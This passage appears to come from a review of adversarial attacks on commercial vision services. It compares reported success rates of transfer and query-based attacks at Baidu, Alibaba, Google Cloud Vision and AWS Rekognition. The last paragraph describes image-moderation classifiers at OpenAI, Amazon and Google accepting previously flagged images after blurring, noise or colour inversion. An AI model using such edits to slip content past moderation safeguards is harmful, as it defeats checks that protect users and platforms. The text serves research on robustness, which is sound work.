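Other transfer tests have been much smaller. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) used a vision transformer to make adversarial examples from 50 images that Baidu's and Alibaba's services had originally classified correctly. Its attack succeeded on 86% of the images at Baidu and 80% at Alibaba. One of the older attacks succeeded on 78% at both, so the difference at Alibaba was one image.

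Zhang and colleagues tested their Adversarial Flatness Attack on Baidu with 60 images, using Inception v3 as the source. They counted an attack as successful if the top label was wrong, and separately if none of the top five labels was right. Their attack beat the rival methods by at least five percentage points on both measures. For targeted attacks, *Everywhere Attack* shows a few images that Google Cloud Vision assigned to the attacker's chosen class, including one labeled "American lobster" with a confidence of 0.89. These illustrations don't give a success rate.

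The transfer attacks succeeded far more often than most of those Mao and colleagues tried on Baidu and Alibaba. The attacks have improved, but the images, the scoring rules and probably the services' models also differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Some results that look similar come from attacks that also query the service. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports 92% success at misleading the top three labels on 50 images at Baidu. The attack creates a perturbation on a source model, then refines it using the service's outputs. Many of the images were misclassified before the queries had finished, so the transferred perturbation probably contributed a lot, but the 92% isn't a transfer rate. *GreedyPixel* (2025) also used a limited number of queries, and lowered Google Cloud Vision's and AWS Rekognition's confidence in the correct class.

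An attacker may not need a source model. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested image-moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google with simple edits such as blurring, adding noise and inverting the colours. Each service accepted some images that it had flagged before the edit. The edits did not use a source model's boundary, so these failures resemble the errors that random pixel changes caused in Mao and colleagues' experiments.
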